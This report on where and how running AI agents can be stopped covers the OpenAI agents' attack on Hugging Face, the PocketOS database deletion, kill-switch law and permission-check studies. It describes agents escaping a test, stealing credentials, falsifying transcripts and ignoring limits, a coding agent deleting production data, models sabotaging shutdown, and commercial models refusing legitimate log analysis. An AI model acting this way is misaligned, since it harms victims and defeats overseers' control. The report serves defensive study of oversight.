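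OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. But in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that roughly 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

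Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the campaign, which covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. That is 387,960 seconds, so the average interval was

387,960 / 17,600 ≈ 22 seconds.

The intrusion's pace varied a lot from day to day. The daily counts below come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026).

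| Date | Actions | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, from 02:28 | 3,779 | 21 seconds |
| 10 July | 1,135 | 76 seconds |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 11 seconds |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22 seconds |
| 13 July, until 14:14 | 1,130 | 45 seconds |

Daily averages can hide bursts too. If half of the actions on 11 July had fallen within two hours, they would have been less than two seconds apart on average, and nobody could have reviewed them one by one. The intervals also cover many agents working at once, so stopping one agent would hardly have changed the pace.

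A fast pace is also a poor sign of danger. An alarm that only counted actions would have recorded the fewest on 10 July, when an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials on the internet and shared them with the others. The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems the next day. They copied private source code early on 13 July, when the campaign was again fairly slow.

### Hugging Face cuts the agents off

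According to OpenAI's timeline, the agents first extracted secrets from a Hugging Face production server at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July. By 16:07 they could run commands there. At 22:43, according to noze, they used a stolen credential to gain administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers managed together).

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company found the intrusion. Its security tools produce a constant stream of mostly harmless alerts, which a language model sorts through for real threats. The link between several alerts revealed the intrusion.

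noze's summary of the later, more detailed timeline is less flattering. Several tools had picked up signs of the attack, but Hugging Face did not raise their priority or put them together while the attack was running. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the company ended the attack two days after detecting it. These accounts would fit together if the software flagged something on Saturday but nobody understood how serious it was until Monday. One of the improvements that Hugging Face announced points the same way: a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes, "any day of the week".

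If the two days are right, detection took at most several hours and containment accounted for most of the delay. AI-assisted monitoring had worked, and a faster detector would have helped little while no one was acting on its alerts.

The agents' last recovered action came at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut network access. By then the agents had been inside for more than 57 hours. Hugging Face also closed the flaws they had used, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials. It could do all of this without knowing who was running the agents, just as Kelp could block a thief's wallet without knowing its owner. The agents worked through an outside computer with no obvious link to OpenAI, and on 16 July Hugging Face still didn't know which model was behind them.

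It's hard to say how much the cut-off prevented. The agents had slowed from 320 actions an hour on 11 July to about 80 on the morning of 13 July. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons they couldn't establish, so the campaign might have faded without the cut-off. But the remaining agents still had working credentials and had copied source code on the morning of 13 July, so Hugging Face had no reason to expect them to stop.

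Replacing stolen credentials fully solves the problem only if the defender knows which ones were stolen. The agents had disguised much of their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face used language models to decode the rest and to analyse more than 17,000 logged events, which took hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, so it switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own machines. A company that plans to use AI in an emergency should therefore check beforehand that the model will not refuse the task.

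The agents opened five private datasets related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets. It could undo most of the intrusion by rebuilding servers and replacing keys, but it could not undo the copying of data and code.

### OpenAI could end the agents but didn't know about the attack

Hugging Face could only shut the agents out of its own systems, much as a protocol can pause its contracts but can't stop a thief from attacking elsewhere. OpenAI could end the agents' runs and had several chances to do so before they reached Hugging Face.

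In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access it was not supposed to have. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents took down an internal software service by overloading it. The next day, staff found that someone had taken control of the service, so they took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it. The tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders of that response did not know about the message board or what it meant. They repaired the damage without dealing with the agents that had caused it, and at 00:06 on 8 July the agents reached the internet again.

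On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the incident, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI learned of its agents' role only because they had gone on to attack its own systems. An alert flagged unusual activity on those systems at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, almost six days after Hugging Face had cut the agents off. The next day, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them.

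In its summary, OpenAI dates initial containment to 20 July, but its detailed timeline shows responders starting to stop ExploitGym runs at 17:37 on 19 July. Containment therefore took at least five and a half hours. During those hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of one of OpenAI's servers and created an administrator account, which staff did not delete until 00:55 the next morning.

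| | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Could switch off | The agents' access to its network, the stolen credentials and the vulnerable features | The agents' runs, the whole test, the agents' network access and the models themselves |
| Could not switch off | The agents | Hugging Face's stolen credentials |
| First effective stop | 13 July | 19 July |

OpenAI still had more to shut down after stopping the runs. By 23 July it had shut down everything else that used the same family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the model most responsible. Because an operator can only shut down the copies it knows about, one more version remained until 29 July, ten days after the alert, when OpenAI found it and shut it down.

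### Would OpenAI's monitors have caught it?

OpenAI has programs that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) claims that the version now in use would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, since many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and one described its own plan as "arguably unauthorized" before going ahead.

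But OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the result has the same weakness as a replay of a past on-chain attack. Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its monitors use. If so, the falsification would not have hidden the attack, but it shows why a monitor needs a record that the agent cannot edit.

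Paging someone also has to lead to a stop. The people who received the 27 June alert correctly identified the test run behind it but let it continue. OpenAI has since improved the default for its most severe alerts by expecting responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. At the average pace of 11 July, the agents would still take about 160 actions in that time. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

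The agents' own reluctance was not enough to halt the intrusion. One agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because it judged this to be outside its task, but it continued after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part at all, but their refusal did not stop the hundreds that took part.

### PocketOS loses its database in nine seconds

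PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing changes. The agent came from the coding tool Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes that the agent then came across credentials that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the hosting company Railway. It found an access token (a string that works like a password) in an unrelated file and sent Railway one command to delete the volume, which held the production database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

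Railway confirms the main facts in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, where Abdelwahab reproduces the same command and explains that Railway's servers accepted it because the token was valid. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the rules it had broken. The confession is weaker evidence, because a language model asked to explain a mistake will produce an explanation whether or not it matches the cause.

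Crane publicly contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, but the data was gone, along with the backups that PocketOS could see. On Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of the people arriving to pick up cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway had recovered the missing data by 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026).

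### What would have saved the database

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could do anything in the company's Railway account. Crane complains that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab replies that Railway offered tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that the setup process steered users towards the broadest kind.

A narrower token might not have prevented the deletion, because the limits Abdelwahab lists mostly concern where a token works, not which actions it allows. If PocketOS needed the token to manage domains for its live service, even the narrowest of these tokens would have covered the production environment, and the agent could presumably still have deleted the volume. Only a token restricted to domain changes would clearly have stopped it.

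An ordinary request for confirmation probably wouldn't have worked either. By its own later explanation, the agent had assumed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it could have sent the confirmation itself. Crane therefore asks for a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message or email to a person. This would have given Crane a good chance of stopping the deletion, provided the message made clear that the volume held production data. Volumes are also deleted so rarely that approving each deletion would take little time. The safety rules in PocketOS's project settings offered no such protection, because they were only instructions for the model to follow.

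Crane couldn't use the backups PocketOS was relying on. Crane writes that Railway kept them in the same volume as the database, while Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made them look unavailable. The database was restored because Railway also kept copies at another site for disasters such as the loss of a data centre, and the agent's token gave no access to those copies.

Customers could not count on this kind of rescue. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, and in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) a Railway employee explained that deletion through the programming interface was immediate and permanent. Deletions made by hand on Railway's website, however, could be undone for 48 hours.

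Railway closed this gap after the PocketOS deletion. Its *Changelog #0288* (2026) announces the same 48-hour delay for both routes. According to a reply to meirelon in *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, the owner also gets an email with a link for restoring the volume. Together, the delay and the email are close to a timelock with an alert and a right to cancel. The delay can confuse people, but being able to undo the deletion of a company's database is worth some confusion. meirelon saw that deleted volumes were still listed, assumed that the command had failed and kept repeating it.

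### Days to respond, or no time at all

The July agents needed many steps, and after each one there was time to prevent the next. They reached the internet at 00:06 on 8 July and extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face 76.5 hours later. On 19 July, OpenAI took about 5.5 hours to get from an alert to its first stop. At that speed, responders who decided to act on an alert 70 hours after the agents reached the internet would still have prevented the breach. Hugging Face then had another 44 hours between the theft of the first secrets and the copying of its source code. People can respond in that much time, even on a weekend if someone is on call.

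At PocketOS, there were only nine seconds in which to stop the deletion. OpenAI's 30-minute rule would be 200 times too slow, and even a one-minute response would have come too late. The database could have been saved only by refusing the command before it ran or by making the deletion reversible. Railway's new rule allows 48 hours to cancel a deletion, so if an agent sent the same command and the owner again took ten minutes to notice, the owner would still have 47 hours and 50 minutes to cancel it.

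## Where a running AI agent can be stopped, and by whom

Railway's 48-hour delay protects a database but doesn't stop the agent that tries to delete it. Railway couldn't end the agent's run because the agent belongs to a customer. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of how law deals with halting dangerous systems, describes this situation as normal. The model's developer, the company using the agent and the infrastructure operators can each stop only part of the system.

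Suppose a wholesaler uses an agent to pay its suppliers. One evening a forged email leads the agent to replace every supplier's bank details with a thief's, and the agent then starts paying the thief one invoice every ten seconds. It has also scheduled 200 payments with the bank for the next morning and passed the foreign invoices to a second agent running on another company's computers.

### Seven places to intervene

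*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a guide for policymakers from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, points out that whoever has technical control over a stop may be neither the developer nor the owner of the AI system. The table applies this to the wholesaler. The times it gives are measured from when somebody decides to act.

| Where | Who controls it | When the stop takes effect | What continues |
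|---|---|---|---|
| The model's inference service | The company that runs the model | At the agent's next request to the model | Commands already running, and agents that use another model |
| The agent loop | The wholesaler | As soon as the process ends | Programs the agent has started, the scheduled payments and the second agent |
| The check on each tool call | The wholesaler | Before the next action runs | The agent itself, and any action the check allows or doesn't see |
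| Credentials | The bank and the wholesaler | When the bank next checks them, or when they expire | Anything the agent can do with other credentials |
| The network | The wholesaler, its network provider or the target | Usually within seconds | Work on the agent's own machine, and instructions already sent |
| The machines | The cloud company or data centre | Usually within seconds | Copies of the agent elsewhere, and instructions already sent |
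| Outside services | The bank | Before the bank executes a payment | The agent, and everything it does elsewhere |

The inference service runs the model and returns its output. The harness calls this service before every action, so if the AI company refuses the next request, new payments stop within about ten seconds. But the AI company probably can't tell that these payments are going to a thief. If the wholesaler has set the harness to switch to a rival's model when the first is unavailable, the agent carries on. And if the wholesaler runs a downloaded model on its own computers, no outside inference service can refuse the request.

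An AI company can also withdraw a model from all its users. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Perez, Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone and didn't fully restore access until 1 July.

The wholesaler can stop the agent more directly by ending the agent loop. A model can write that it refuses to shut down, but as Perez points out, this has no effect unless the program around it executes the output. Ending that program does not cancel the 200 scheduled payments or stop the second agent, so the harness should keep a list of everything the agent has started elsewhere, in a place the agent cannot edit.

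A check on each tool call can be more selective. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes one that takes the agent's earlier actions into account. For example, an agent that has read confidential files could lose permission to send anything outside the company for the rest of the session. The wholesaler's check could hold any payment to an account whose details had changed that day. The core of Tallam's program decides in less than ten microseconds, which is fast enough to check every call. But Tallam hasn't tested the full system on a live agent benchmark, and a check like this will miss a theft that breaks none of its rules.

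Revoking the agent's credentials stops it from using the bank account even if the process is still running. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The company says this works even if the agent tries to evade it, but it can only work for credentials the product has on record. The agent at PocketOS used a token it had found in an unrelated file. Some services also accept a token until it expires, without checking whether the issuer has revoked it.

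Network and hardware stops can be narrow or very broad. In examples from Feldgoise and colleagues, a network stop blocks one internet address or cuts the connections between many, and a hardware stop disconnects one chip or a whole data centre. A target can also impose a network stop, as Hugging Face did in July. But if the wholesaler cuts its own internet connection, it can no longer log in to the bank to cancel the morning's payments.

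Chips could also have a stop built in. In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that run only with a valid licence, according to Axios. This might work against an operator who refuses to cooperate. How quickly it could stop an agent would depend on how often the licence needs renewing. With a weekly licence, an agent could run for up to seven days after the regulator decided not to renew.

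Only the bank can stop the 200 scheduled payments. It has all night to do so, but somebody has to tell it, and that is often the difficulty. Feldgoise and colleagues write that before ordering a stop, someone has to work out where the incident is coming from, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, how to reach them and how to verify the result. Answering these questions adds to the time it takes to contain the incident. The wholesaler could answer several in advance by keeping the bank's emergency number to hand and rehearsing the call. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, nobody may know where it is running, and Feldgoise and colleagues expect that stopping it could take several broader measures at once.

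### Pausing, redirecting, terminating and reversing

Pausing an agent holds its loop between two steps and keeps its working memory, so the wholesaler can look at what it was doing and let it resume. A false alarm then causes only a delay, which makes pausing a sensible first response to weak evidence.

Redirecting leaves the agent running with different instructions or fewer powers. For example, the agent might keep preparing payments that only a person can send. Tallam lists several ways to redirect an agent: the system can narrow what the agent may do, change the details of an action, hold the action until some condition is met, or pass the decision to a person. Customers notice less when an agent loses one power than when it disappears. But redirecting works only if the new limits cover whatever the agent was doing wrong.

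Terminating ends the process for good, and anything the harness hasn't saved is lost, including evidence of what went wrong. None of these three recovers a payment that has reached the thief. The wholesaler can get that payment reversed only if the thief's bank cooperates and the money is still there.

### Stopping in a safe state

Suppose the agent pays each invoice in two steps, first sending the money and then marking the invoice as paid. If the wholesaler kills the process between the two steps, the money has gone but the invoice still looks unpaid, and whoever restarts the work will pay it again. Combining the steps into one atomic transaction would prevent this, but that is rarely possible across a bank and a company's own accounts. The harness can instead finish or undo the current step before it ends the process. It can also give each payment a unique number so that the bank rejects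 a repeat.

Perez compares this with shutting down a chemical plant, where cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion the operators were trying to prevent. A train disaster in Canada shows how a correct stop can make matters worse. On 5 July 2013 an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the town of Lac-Mégantic, with too few hand brakes to hold it without the air brakes. That night a fire broke out in the lead locomotive. Firefighters shut down its engine, following the railway's instructions, which left no engine running to supply the air brakes. The pressure leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where 47 people died. The Canadian and US authorities responded with rules for securing stopped trains.

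Machinery standards distinguish between cutting a machine's power immediately and bringing the machine to rest first. An agent's operator needs both options. If the wholesaler takes a minute to wind the agent down, the thief receives six more payments, so it is better to kill the process and risk paying one invoice twice. An orderly shutdown is probably better for an agent halfway through reorganising a healthy database. A program outside the agent should carry out that shutdown, since the operator may be stopping the agent because it no longer follows instructions.

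### Asking the agent to stop

A website's owner has no access to the harness of a visiting agent, but can block the agent or try to stop it with text on the page. Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, tested the second approach with a benchmark called KILLBENCH. They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data, and worded them to get past the models' usual refusals. They put a stop signal in the second page each agent opened, then recorded whether and when the agent stopped.

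Four signals were tested. The first was a direct command, the second was a string of characters optimised by computer to make a particular model refuse, and the third was a legal notice citing computer-crime laws. The fourth was hidden text, refined by automated trial and error, that was meant to make the model judge its own task illegitimate.

Some agents refuse the request before they see the signal, so the main score excludes them. If 40 of 100 agents refused before seeing the signal and 30 stopped as soon as they saw it, the score would be 30 / (100 − 40) = 50%.

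The signals did not work every time, and their success rate depended heavily on the model. All four also stopped some harmless agents when Lee and colleagues tested them on 250 ordinary tasks. A website that used such a signal would therefore turn away some legitimate visitors and still let some attackers through. Real results would probably be worse, because KILLBENCH delivered the signal to every agent that was still working. On a real website, the agent might never open the page containing the signal, or its software might strip out hidden text.

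A stop that relies on text instructions can also be too easy to trigger. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and gave its administrator rights to a stranger who had changed their display name to match the owner's.

Even the rightful operator shouldn't rely on asking the model to stop. In experiments that Perez cites, some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs so that they could finish a task, despite explicit instructions to allow the shutdown. Those experiments were artificial, but in a different test with realistic tasks the comparable figure was about 16%, which is still far too high for an emergency stop. An operator who controls the process can end it without the model's agreement.

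### Who may order a stop

The wholesaler may stop its own agent at any time. Legislators have started to consider when the wholesaler must be able to stop it, and who else may require the wholesaler to do so.

The EU AI Act requires that the person overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. Companies that use such systems must also suspend them when they have reason to think there is a risk. Perez objects that the Act doesn't settle who may order a halt, on what evidence, what counts as a safe state or when the system may restart. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose, so these duties probably wouldn't cover an agent that pays invoices. Only seven of the 40 laws and other AI governance documents that Perez surveyed contain binding requirements on stopping.

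In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026. The draft text of the U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. They would have to be able to stop the model's inference, cut off all its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

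- Someone or something interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

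The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, with fines of up to $20 million a day for disobeying. It would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. If the government waited for that report, it could help only with an incident that lasts for weeks, but the bill doesn't prevent it from acting sooner on other information. In mid-November, Feldgoise and colleagues still described such kill-switch requirements as proposals.

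In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, published by the legal outlet Lawfare, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) object that lawmakers have left dangerously unclear who would trigger a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill answers the first point by naming the Secretary, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The second objection is stronger, because the bill requires the ability to shut the system down but doesn't define shutdown. If an AI company stopped its model, the wholesaler's 200 payments would still be waiting at the bank.

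The bill's loss-of-control trigger is very broad. Read literally, it might cover a coding agent that deletes the wrong database, though any order would have to be proportionate. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the bill as a response to the July attack on Hugging Face and the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models, but it may cover neither. The July attack began in a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion for structured testing applied. In June the government pointed to a way around the models' safeguards, which is not among the bill's triggers.

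The bill would still be an improvement on the law as it stood in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an earlier Lawfare article by Alan Rozenshtein, who argued that the government had enormous power over advanced AI and no coherent framework for when to use it. The bill sets conditions, requires a report to Congress and lets the company appeal to a court. But it doesn't specify how an order ends if the company loses its appeal or never makes one.

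An opinion piece in CyberScoop raises a different objection, that mandatory shutdown controls would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit. It compares them to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption chip with a built-in way for US officials to read messages. The comparison is only partly fair, because a thief with a Clipper key could have read private messages, but one who can only shut down a model learns nothing from it. Similarly, a thief with a pause guardian's key can't withdraw deposits. An outage could still do serious harm if hospitals and power companies rely on the model. The bill tells the Secretary to consider that risk when writing the rules, along with the option of moving users to a backup or an earlier version.

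Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen oppose the bill in *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (Washington Examiner, 2026). They open with an AI that locks out its controllers by changing the passwords on its own servers, and treat this as science fiction. The scenario became less far-fetched in July, when OpenAI's agents created an administrator account on a company server. If anything, it supports putting the switch where the agent has no access.

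### What stopped AI systems in 1,213 incidents

Perez also studied how often anyone stops a harmful AI system in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez examined 1,400 incidents and dropped 187 in which AI played only an incidental part. In 972 of the remaining 1,213 (80%), there was no stop at all.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
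|---|---|
| A private decision, such as the developer withdrawing it | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| A technical cut-off inside the system | 32 |
| Nothing | 972 |

This doesn't mean that attempts to stop AI systems fail four times out of five, because the database, like the two on-chain datasets, seldom includes stops that quietly prevented harm. Perez also didn't count withdrawals that came after the harm was complete, so a nine-second deletion is an incident without a stop, however quickly staff react. Many entries concern deepfakes and misinformation, which have little to do with agents.

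Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently did the first round of classification. They agreed on what had stopped the system in 80% of incidents, but much of that agreement could be chance, since two coders who put most incidents in the same category will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. The kappa was 0.46, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63% of incidents. On whether a stop had been feasible, the models agreed in 60% of incidents, with a kappa of 0.32.

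Two models can also agree and both be wrong. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases they had agreed on and changed five. When the models disagreed, Perez followed rules written before the full set was resolved, and personally decided the cases involving agents or physical harm.

The weaker agreement on feasibility matters because Perez's main conclusion depends on it. Perez judges that in 632 of the 972 incidents without a stop, a stop was possible but nobody had provided for it, and that 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority rather than technology. That result relies heavily on counting deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps. Someone who thought the main obstacle was detecting such content would classify many of these incidents as technical gaps.

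The pattern reverses among the 120 systems that act over several steps with little supervision. Somebody or something stopped 32% of them. Among those that could have been stopped but weren't, 30 lacked the technology to stop them and five lacked anyone with the authority. But 23 of those 30 were vehicles or robots and only six were software agents, which is too few to show what usually prevents people from stopping a software agent.

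## Which on-chain mechanisms would work on AI agents and which would not

Blockchains provide much more evidence than Perez's handful of software agents, but each on-chain mechanism relies on some property of a blockchain and may fail where that property is missing. A pause, for example, works because every call to a contract goes through the same switch. The table lists what each mechanism needs and whether agent systems provide it. "Analogy" means the judgement is based on the blockchain cases and on how agents work, without tests or incidents involving agents.

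| On-chain mechanism | What it relies on | Do agent systems have it? | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check inside the transaction | Nothing takes effect without passing the check | Yes, if the check sits in the database or payment service itself | Tests on agents |
| Withdrawal limit | A quantity to count and a single exit | Yes for money and deleted records, less so for copied data | Analogy |
| Timelock | A system that enforces the wait | Yes, where the outside service offers it | PocketOS and analogy |
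| Approval that expires | An end date that the system checks | Yes | Database tests and analogy |
| Pause guardian | One switch that everyone shares | Only at services that every copy of the agent needs | Analogy and one product |
| Freeze by an outside service | A company that controls the asset | Yes, at banks, hosting companies and the like | The July attack and analogy |
| Mempool watching | A public queue of coming actions | No, but the operator can hold each call | How agents work |
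| Rescue by front-running | Funds that only one party can take | No | How agents work |
| Atomic reversal | One ledger for all the steps | Only within a single database | Database tests |
| Halt of a whole network | One state that all the computers share | No | The July attack |

### Fast rules and slower models

A harness can compare a tool call with a list of rules almost instantly. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) timed two simple filters over 10,000 calls per setting with a simulated model, and they averaged 0.1 to 0.3 milliseconds. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a checker with 170 rules that takes a few milliseconds. It also undoes common ways of disguising a command and checks for dangerous sequences, such as reading a password file, encoding it and sending it out. It classified 95% of Yang's own 300 scenarios correctly, though that figure doesn't separate false alarms from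 misses.

Using a language model as the checker takes longer. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) trained a small model to decide whether to execute each proposed action, ask the user or refuse. It added 1.57 seconds to the 3.75 seconds the agent needed for each step. Llama Guard 3, a simpler safety model, took 0.15 seconds but output only "safe" or "unsafe", so a person would have to work out why.

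An extra second and a half would be a serious handicap in a race for the next block, but an agent's operator can make the agent wait. At 10,000 calls a day, a check of 1.57 seconds adds about 4.4 hours of waiting, though this would be divided among any agents working in parallel. A check of 0.2 milliseconds adds two seconds.

### Checking at the moment of the write

Even a fast check can run too early. Suppose an agent reads that a dataset has passed validation and decides to publish it. Before the agent publishes it, another program marks the dataset as failed. A check that ran just before that change would have approved the publication.

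In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026), Zheng, Long and colleagues forced changes like this between the check and the write in the PostgreSQL database. When the program checked first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same share as with no check. When the safety condition was part of the write, none of 3,520 writes broke the declared conditions. This kind of write took a median of 0.19 milliseconds and is the closest counterpart to a check inside an atomic transaction.

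The choice of condition greatly affected how much harmless work the check blocked. One version rejected any write to a record that had changed since the agent read it. It was just as safe, but it blocked 80% of the 1,600 harmless cases, such as those where only an audit field had changed. The version that stated the actual requirement ("validation passed") blocked none of them. But all five hazards that the declared conditions didn't cover got through. Developers who write assertions for the Credible Layer face the same problem.

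The check also has to get its facts from somewhere other than the model. When it relied on the record's version number that the model had written in its request, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes, and the figure was close to 15% for one small model. When the harness recorded the number itself, there were no unsafe writes. These were small models in scripted scenarios, so the exact rates may not carry over to stronger ones, but the precaution adds almost no overhead.

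### How often the checks are wrong

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model-based check that replaces the user's approval in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Read-only tools and edits to files inside the project skip this check. Most other actions go to a fast filter, and a slower check re-examines whatever the filter flags.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same system deliberately ambiguous tasks, where the user's aim was clear but how much the system was allowed to change was not. The table compares the results with those for Safety Sentry. For Safety Sentry, a false alarm is an unnecessary question to the user, and a miss is an action it executed when it should have asked.

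| Check | Tested on | False alarms | Misses | False alarms per 10,000 harmless calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, fast filter only | Calls by Anthropic employees | 8.5% | 6.6% | 850 |
| Claude Code, both stages | Calls by Anthropic employees | 0.4% | 17% | 40 |
| Claude Code, both stages | Ambiguous tasks, examined calls only | 31.9% | 70.3% | 3,190 |
| Safety Sentry | Services similar to its training data | 5.05% | 4.96% | 505 |
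| Safety Sentry | An email service new to it | 16.5% | 7.7% | 1,650 |

Anthropic measured the 17% on only 52 dangerous actions, so the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The much higher rate on ambiguous tasks doesn't contradict it, because those tasks were designed to be hard. The miss rate on those tasks was 81%, including actions that the check never examined. More than a third of the agents' changes were edits to project files, which Anthropic exempts from the check because developers can review them later. Agents often used such edits to get the same result as a command that the check would have examined. ERC-7265 has a similar weakness, because it protects only money that passes through the breaker.

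If ten of 10,000 calls a day are dangerous, the full Claude Code check flags about eight of them and about 40 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in six is correct. That is close to LookAhead's rate in live use, where one flag in five was correct.

But a false alarm does much less harm with AI agents. Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. Only that task is delayed, whereas a false pause at a protocol affects all its users. An operator can therefore accept a check that raises false alarms far too often for a lending protocol.

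### Consent is harder to measure than a balance

A contract can detect that a quarter of its money has left by comparing two balances, but a check on an AI agent can't calculate from a database whether the owner wanted a record deleted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

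*StepGuard* (2026) presents another model-based check and analyses 268 misses. In the largest group, 19.8%, the check failed to recognise malicious intent. Misunderstood tools, misjudged permission or privacy limits, and risks that built up over several steps each accounted for 17.5%. The check's false alarms came mostly from excessive caution.

Human approval stopped far fewer dangerous commands than an automatic check did in a study reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The researchers had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and, at one point, replaced an ordinary approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

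Adding the testers' judgement to the automatic check would have helped very little. They caught only six commands that the check had allowed, which would have raised the total from 937 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The testers might have been more careful if they had been working on their own projects. Anthropic also sells the product that did better.

Human approval may still be useful despite the study's findings. Users of Claude Code reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of the plans it presents, so they seem to consider some decisions carefully. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The practical lesson is to ask for approval rarely and to describe the full consequences of what is being approved. Requiring more than one person to approve doesn't solve the problem if an attacker can mislead them, as happened with Drift's two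 signers.

Attackers also adapt to model-based checks. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and Anthropic strengthened its check in response. The miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

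### Caps, delays and approvals that expire

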